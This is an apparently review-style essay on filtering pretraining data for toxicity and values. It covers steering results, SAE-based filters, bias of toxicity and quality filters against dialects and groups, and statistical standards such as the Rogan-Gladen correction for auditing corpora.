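The idea that early exposure helps later correction comes from an experiment with abusive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, a web corpus whose makers had already removed most toxic text. They added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in steps of 5% until the posts made up a quarter of the data. They trained two models on each mixture and used an automatic classifier to score the models' writing for toxicity from 0 to 100. The scores below are for prompts about groups such as ethnic and sexual minorities.

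| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering here means shifting the model's activations away from a direction for toxicity as it generates text. Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it. With any of the four corrections, it was the less toxic of the two, though by under two points when the correction was training on example answers.

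Li and colleagues explain this by the overlap between concepts in the model's activations. The directions for different concepts overlap somewhat, and a concept that is rare in the training text may overlap more with others. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the one for informal speech. Moving an activation 5 units away from toxicity then also moves it 4 units away from informality, so the model becomes more formal as well as less toxic. If the cosine were 0.2, the activation would move only 1 unit away from informality. In tiny artificial models, they found that giving a rare pattern more training data reduced its overlap with the others. The evidence from the language models was weaker. Probes for toxicity were more accurate on models trained with 4chan data, but only by about one percentage point on average.

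Adding 4chan posts helped steering most when they made up about 10% of the pretraining data, and helped less beyond that. Strong steering brought the toxicity score down to 2.6 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The study compared adding 4chan posts with having almost no toxic text, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer removes the small share of toxic text from an ordinary web corpus.

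If the geometric explanation is right, filtering can also make models harder to audit. If a developer removes most of the contempt from a corpus, the next model's contempt direction may be harder to separate from other concepts, and so harder to measure.

### Why filtering works better on knowledge

Filtering has worked much better when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their models were the same size as those of Tice and colleagues, who built their unfiltered model from one of O'Brien's. The stronger filter used a list of technical terms and removed about 8% of the web documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about this biology when they couldn't see the possible answers side by side, and their general abilities didn't measurably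 suffer. The filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. The models could still use a fact if someone put it in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with filtering for toxicity. They tested models that Pratyush Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that these didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They speculate that filtering works better for technical facts because these are precise and appear in few documents, while a propensity such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. For example, a model can put together an insult from words it learned in other contexts, but it can't work out the correct dose of a drug from unrelated text.

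Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest a related reason. They removed medical text from pretraining data, then taught models to refuse medical questions. Models trained with their best filtering method learned this more readily than a model trained on unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford think this is because the filtered models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This shortcut doesn't work for toxicity, because a model trained on filtered text will still have seen most of the words that toxic writers use.

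The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* reduced misaligned choices, so the contrast between knowledge and values isn't absolute. But that blocklist could remove most discussion of AI because the subject has its own vocabulary, which contempt for the poor lacks. In this respect, contempt for the poor is more like toxicity than virology.

### Whose text the filters remove

Filters for toxicity and quality also make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that C4's filtering was associated with fewer mentions of groups vulnerable to discrimination, as Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) recount in *What Are They Filtering Out?* C4's makers had used a blocklist of sexual words, which doesn't account for context and so also catches sex education and writing by gay and transgender people.

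Quality filters have a different bias. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that filters trained to prefer text like Wikipedia and pages shared on Reddit favoured writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. The review also cites 2024 work by Li Lucy and colleagues, which found that such filters systematically exclude some communities and topics. It reports that language-detection programs are unreliable for minority dialects and small languages, so a filter meant to keep only English can remove English dialects. Such losses can leave models worse at understanding and writing these dialects, according to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025).

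Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on web pages from 2024, counting how many sentences about named men and women each one removed. A blocklist of sexual words removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. A toxicity classifier removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively. Perspective API, another toxicity classifier, removed about 0.1% for every group. The two quality filters removed far more text, and they removed a larger share of the sentences about men than of those about women. One of them removed 45% of the sentences about Western men and 33% of those about Western women. The paper's conclusion that filters affect women most therefore holds only for the filters aimed at harm.

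A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports larger gaps. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the sexual-word blocklist flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people, 49% of those mentioning people who aren't transgender, and 99% of those mentioning Central Americans. These percentages also depend on how many sentences the other filters flagged. For example, the blocklist might flag 10 in every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, while the other filters flag 10 more about the first group and 3 more about the second. The blocklist's share would then be 10 out of 20, or 50%, for the first group and 10 out of 13, or 77%, for the second, even though it flags both groups at the same rate. The study therefore doesn't show how much more often the blocklist would remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender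 person than one about someone who isn't transgender.

The filters also disagreed. On the sentences about Central Americans, one toxicity classifier flagged 8% and another 0.4%, so which groups have text about them removed depends on the filter. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including a review that described a drag queen as a likely stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. But the researchers had picked many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so the filters' error rate on a whole corpus could be lower.

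If a feature mostly fires on slurs and the names of groups, a filter built on it would remove much the same text as a blocklist, including what members of those groups write about themselves.

### Filters built from features

No published experiment appears to have scored a pretraining corpus for values with SAE features, removed the flagged text and trained a new model on the rest. The closest is the medical experiment by Rathi and Radford, who used features to build their filter:

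1. They took a ready-made SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had a language model label its features, and kept about 600 with medical labels that had scored at least 0.9 in an automatic check.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features fired far above their average on it. They also marked its neighbours if any of the features fired on them, so that "insert the catheter" would count as a whole.
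3. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens marked in this way.
4. They ran the classifier over the whole corpus, removed the medical tokens, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on what remained.

The filter worked very well. When Rathi and Radford removed single tokens, their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. They used the SAE's features only to supply examples for the classifier. They didn't run the SAE over the whole corpus, partly because of the expense and partly because SAEs are worse than simple probes at classification.

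This is good evidence that features can help to build a filter for a subject. It is weaker evidence that they can help to build one for values, because "catheter" is a medical word whoever uses it, while a contemptuous sentence may express the writer's own view or quote someone else's. Removing single tokens could even make matters worse. If a filter deleted "The strong owe nothing to the weak" from an editorial that condemns the idea, the next model would be trained on the condemnation without the statement it condemns.

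Researchers have also used SAEs to choose data for post-training. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) chose problems for models that learn mathematics by trial and error. They had a small model attempt each problem, and used its SAE to estimate how much training on that problem would change each feature. They kept problems with large estimated changes that differed from those of problems already chosen, plus the problems the small model always got wrong. They then grouped the problems by which features they activated, and ordered each group from easy to hard.

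A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 52.6% accuracy on six mathematics tests after training on about 43% of the problems, selected and ordered by the method, compared with 49.5% after ordinary training on all of them. It also reached a given accuracy in 42% fewer steps. Selection and ordering helped a model with 7 billion parameters too, but by less. With IRDS, another SAE-based method, which only selects problems, the smaller model reached 50.1%.

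These results show that features contain information about which examples are worth training on, and that a small model's features can guide the training of a larger one. A developer who wants to use the current model's features to choose data for the next one would need something similar to hold for values. But Jing and colleagues didn't rely on the features' labels, so a mislabelled feature would have done no harm. They could also check every answer automatically, so a wrong choice of problems would have shown up as lower accuracy. A developer filtering for contempt would depend on the label, and has no set of correct answers to check the finished model's values against.

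## What evidence a filtering decision should require

Nobody has ground truth for a model's values, so a developer who wants to filter for them has to test the filter itself. Researchers have published protocols for several of the necessary tests, though mostly for other purposes.

### Judging a method by the choices it improves

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue, without reporting new experiments, that researchers should judge data attribution by whether it leads to better choices of training data. They separate five questions: which data contributed to a behaviour, what property of the data might explain this, whether that property predicts new results, whether changing the data helps, and how the data shape the model's computation. Evidence on one question doesn't settle the others. For example, documents that taught the current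 model a skill may add little to later training. For them, a readable label is only a hypothesis, because the source or wording of the documents could produce the same scores.

The main example Matlin and colleagues give is work by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, who trained Pythia 160M on a billion tokens of web pages and used influence functions to find the documents behind its toxic output. Leaving out the highest-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by 10% at most. Leaving out half cut it by 33%, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Some harmless documents had scored highly alongside the toxic ones because they contained odd tokens or shared common function words with the toxic examples. After correcting for this, Coalson and colleagues penalized the model for learning from about 2% of the tokens, and toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Matlin and colleagues point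 out that all the tokens came from the same set of web pages, so the result doesn't show that the method works on new text. It also doesn't show that the method beats a classifier that uses little compute, once the compute needed to find the tokens is included.

They want every comparison to include the compute used to find and test each filter. Suppose a developer uses 300 GPU-hours on a feature-based filter and 10 on a keyword filter. The model trained on the keyword-filtered text should then get 290 extra GPU-hours of training. If it is as good as the other model, the features weren't worth the extra compute.

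In the sample protocol from Matlin and colleagues, researchers find a criterion using one body of text and test it on another. They use each competing method to select 10 billion tokens from the second body, then train a billion-parameter model on each selection with at least three seeds. The new criterion succeeds if its models do significantly better than the best rival's on tests that weren't used to find it. No other ability may fall by more than about half a percentage point, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, may rise by at most 1%. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if attribution can't win such comparisons.

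### Eight standards

An audit of values also makes claims about what texts express, and two other fields have useful methods for checking such claims. In content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. In epidemiology, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews a formula that corrects a count of cases for errors in the test that found them.

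The middle column below lists published practice. The right-hand column extends that practice to audits of values. These extensions are inferences from the experiments on features, topic models and word embeddings.

| Standard | Published practice | Inferred extension |
|---|---|---|
| A claim fixed in advance | Matlin and colleagues set the rule for success before the test | Fix the features, labels and cut-offs too |
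| Several seeds | Korznikov and colleagues ask for several SAE seeds where feasible | Drop any claim that depends on one dictionary |
| A random baseline | Korznikov and colleagues train three partly frozen SAEs | Add a copy of the model with random weights |
| Blind human coding | Dobi and colleagues check labels on a sample that includes low-risk items | Readers mark what the writer endorses, without seeing scores |
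| Contrasts between words and content | Liga and colleagues compare matched pairs with and without "morally" | Compare passages that express contempt with passages that quote it |
| Results by dialect and genre | Edwards and colleagues estimate error rates by group where they differ | Apply this to each dialect and genre in the corpus |
| Comparison at equal cost | Matlin and colleagues give cheaper methods the same total budget | Include keyword counts and a language-model classifier |
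| A small retraining test | Matlin and colleagues train billion-parameter models on the selected text | Test values again after post-training |

These standards address problems that researchers have already run into. Mahran and Simbeck's readings of Austen could explain both strong and weak links, which is harder to do when the claim is fixed in advance. In Paulo and Belrose's test, two SAEs for the same model shared only 30% of their features, and researchers couldn't detect that disagreement from a single run.

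Korznikov and colleagues found that partly frozen SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on some tests, and they wrote a checklist for using the frozen versions as baselines. Researchers train the frozen versions on the same data and with the same settings as the SAE under test, run the same tests on all of them, and report the gap on each test instead of a single pass or fail. The checklist is meant for new types of SAE, but an auditor could also use it for a single feature.

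People need to read the documents because labels are often wrong. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports a hand check of 200 random features from one SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no clear common theme. Of the other 45, only 23 had accurate labels. People should also read low-scoring documents, because some well-labelled features in Tian and colleagues' test fired on at most a fifth of the passages they should have detected.

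The contrasts guard against features that respond to the word "morally", which Liga and colleagues found in every dictionary they tested. In another comparison, the dictionaries separated moral matters from other norms more sharply than they separated those norms from one another, but only when the prompt contained that word. Results by genre guard against the mistake Schmidt and colleagues found in the Google Books study, where a growing share of fiction looked like a surge in distorted thinking. An auditor also needs to check labels within each group, because one of Schmidt's topics mixed Atlantic shipping with Pacific whaling, and to use several sets of prompts, because Antoniak and Mimno's word lists gave conflicting results.

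Features also need to be compared with simpler tools. Peng and colleagues describe a test on 500 concepts in which four simpler methods, including prompting a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Retraining is necessary because deleting data can make a model worse even when the labels are correct. In one experiment by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, removing a fifth of a harmful-advice dataset made the model behave worse.

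### Accurate counts and mistaken deletions

Suppose 0.5% of a million documents endorse the view that the strong owe nothing to the weak. A detector flags 90% of these documents (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the view | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Don't endorse it | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
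| All | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18% of the flagged documents endorse the view. A developer who deleted all 24,400 would make more than four mistakes for every correct deletion. For 90% of the deletions to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.95% at the same sensitivity. Dobi and colleagues describe the same problem for rule-breaking content that gets 0.1% of views. If the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags breaks no rule. They therefore design their prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. Experts who review these false alarms usually find borderline material.

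The same detector can still produce an accurate count. As *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, points out, estimating how common something is doesn't require perfect classification. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive results is a poor estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction:

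prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top line is the share flagged minus the false alarm rate. The bottom line is the difference between the rates at which the detector flags endorsing and other documents. In the example, this gives

(0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 / 0.88 = 0.005

which is the true 0.5%.

Suppose the detector mistakes some ordinary idioms of one dialect for contempt, so that its specificity there is 97%. If 0.5% of the documents in this dialect endorse the view, the detector flags 3.435% of them. A developer who uses the overall specificity of 98% will estimate the rate as 0.01435 / 0.88, or about 1.6%, more than three times the true rate. With the correct specificity for the dialect, the formula gives 0.5% again.

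*Data Caricatures* (2025) found that 13 of 16 real filters were more likely to remove texts in African American Language than texts in White Mainstream English. Eleven of the 16 were also more likely to keep transcripts of African American speech than hip-hop lyrics or tweets. A developer who measured error rates only on transcripts could therefore badly misjudge a filter's effect on tweets.

The correction also needs a very precise estimate of specificity. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant people (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The formula lowered this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV.

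In the corpus example, if the developer estimated specificity from 1,000 documents that don't endorse the view, the corrected figure could be off by about a percentage point in either direction, which is twice the figure. Reducing that error to a tenth of a point would take about 100,000 such documents. Reading a random sample of 20,000 documents, without using the detector, would give an equally precise estimate.

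The detector is more helpful for choosing which documents people should read. They could read 1,000 flagged documents and 5,000 unflagged ones in random order, without knowing which are which. Each flagged document would count for 24.4 documents in the final estimate, and each unflagged one for about 195. The estimate would be slightly more precise than one from the random sample of 20,000, although its margin of error would be rough because the readers would probably find only two or three documents that the detector missed. Pinterest uses a similar method. An item with a high risk score is more likely to be sampled, but the score is never used to label it, and every item has some chance of being sampled.

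No formula can make up for a detector that finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge of chatbot conversations that flagged no faults in one dataset, so there was nothing for a formula to correct. A contempt feature that almost never fires on documents in a small language has the same problem.

Before deleting documents, the developer could check the 24,400 flagged ones with a second detector. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, applies its correction only to reports that an earlier stage selected. Among all the reports, where about one in a thousand is relevant, even a good detector would produce more false alarms than true cases. If the second detector in the corpus example had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, 91% of the documents that both flagged would endorse the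 view. In practice, two detectors that respond to the same insults will make many of the same mistakes.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Matlin and colleagues say that a test should be proportionate to a decision's cost and uncertainty, but they don't set levels. A reasonable scale for features would have four levels.

| Use of the features | Cost of a mistake | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
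| Choosing documents to read | Some of a reader's time | A plausible label |
| Publishing a description of the corpus | A false claim about the people who wrote it | Everything except the equal-cost comparison and retraining |
| Changing how often training samples a document | A model that learns too much or too little from some sources | All eight standards |
| Deleting documents | A model that never sees some texts | All eight, plus a minimum share of correct deletions for every dialect and genre |

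An auditor who concludes from the features that a corpus lacks some attitude is describing the corpus, not just choosing documents to read. The conclusion therefore needs the evidence that a description of the corpus would require.

A developer who knows a detector's error rates can publish an accurate description of the corpus even if the detector is wrong about some documents. The developer in the example could correctly report that 0.5% of the corpus endorses the view, but that estimate would not justify deleting the flagged documents, because most of them don't endorse it.

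Reducing a document's weight is milder than deleting it. If the developer in the example sampled flagged documents half as often, endorsing documents would fall from 0.5% of the training text to about 0.28%, assuming all documents are the same length. Deleting the flagged documents would reduce the share to about 0.05%, but would also remove the 19,900 harmless ones among them. A developer who keeps a copy of the original corpus can reverse either decision for the next model, but correcting the current model may require pretraining it again.

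### Cost and the filters already in use

The retraining test is inexpensive on small models, which matters because developers may object that these standards cost too much and that demanding them would leave cruder filters in place. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* had 6.9 billion parameters, was trained on 550 billion tokens and cost roughly $35,000. Training cost grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens should cost about 1/380 as much, or under $100. Comparing five filters with three seeds each would then cost about $1,400.

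A model this small may not show the trait at all, with or without the filter. Matlin and colleagues would leave out tests on which the model does no better than chance, in which case the developer would need a larger model. *Alignment Pretraining* found that post-training can change which corpus produces the best-behaved model, so the developer would also have to post-train the small models.

Paying people to read the documents may cost more than the computing. At two minutes each, 6,000 documents would take one person 200 hours, and blind coding needs at least two people. Language models can do much of this work once the developer has checked their labels against human labels. Dobi and colleagues report that using language models as labellers cost less than a tenth as much as human review alone, at comparable quality.

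The objection is right that if only new methods have to be tested, old ones stay in use whether they work or not. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two quality filters that show why this is a problem. The one that favoured text like Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences in their sample, but less than 10% of the sentences that harm filters had flagged. The one that favoured pages shared on Reddit removed 45% of all sentences and about 31% of the flagged ones. Neither filter is designed to find harmful text, and a developer who relied on either one for that would have removed fewer flagged sentences than by deleting the same number of sentences at random.

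The harm filters can disagree with each other. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. Developers also seldom publish enough for outsiders to check their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that most language models come without the scripts needed to reproduce their filtering.

Developers can answer the objection by holding every option to the same tests, including the current blocklist and not filtering at all. A feature-based filter would then only have to beat the alternatives at the same cost. Even if a third of its deletions were mistakes, it might deserve adoption if two-thirds of the blocklist's deletions were mistakes and models retrained using the blocklist behaved no better. A developer who can't afford to test any filter properly can still use features to choose documents to read.

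### Which values to remove

No experiment can show which values a developer ought to remove. People who agree about what a text says can disagree about whether a model should learn from it. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and judged whether each should be removed. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but both wanted to keep most of them, so they would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46.

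They also explained the possible harms of keeping a sentence and of removing it. On politics, they cited slanted framing as a reason to remove 17 sentences and the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54. On hatred, they cited hate speech or discrimination as a reason to remove 14 sentences and first-person testimony as a reason to keep 16. A more accurate detector wouldn't resolve such conflicts, because someone would still have to decide how much testimony is worth losing to remove a given amount of hate speech.

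Measurement can still settle many of the facts that people argue from. Suppose one person wants to remove text that expresses contempt for the poor because they believe it makes models callous towards poor users. If well-powered retraining tests find that removing the text doesn't change how models treat poor users, that reason fails. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build a product from such text, whatever its effect on the model, would have no reason to change their mind. Both people can use an estimate of how many documents the filter would remove, and how many of those were written by poor people describing how others treat them.

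People reviewing a document should judge separately whether the writer endorses the attitude and whether the document should stay in the corpus. If they disagree about endorsement, its definition may need work. If they agree about endorsement but disagree about keeping the document, clearer instructions probably won't help, and a developer who reports only the majority's answer hides a dispute about values. Stranisci and colleagues recommend asking members of the affected groups how a corpus should represent them. A developer could show them samples of what each filter would remove before choosing one.
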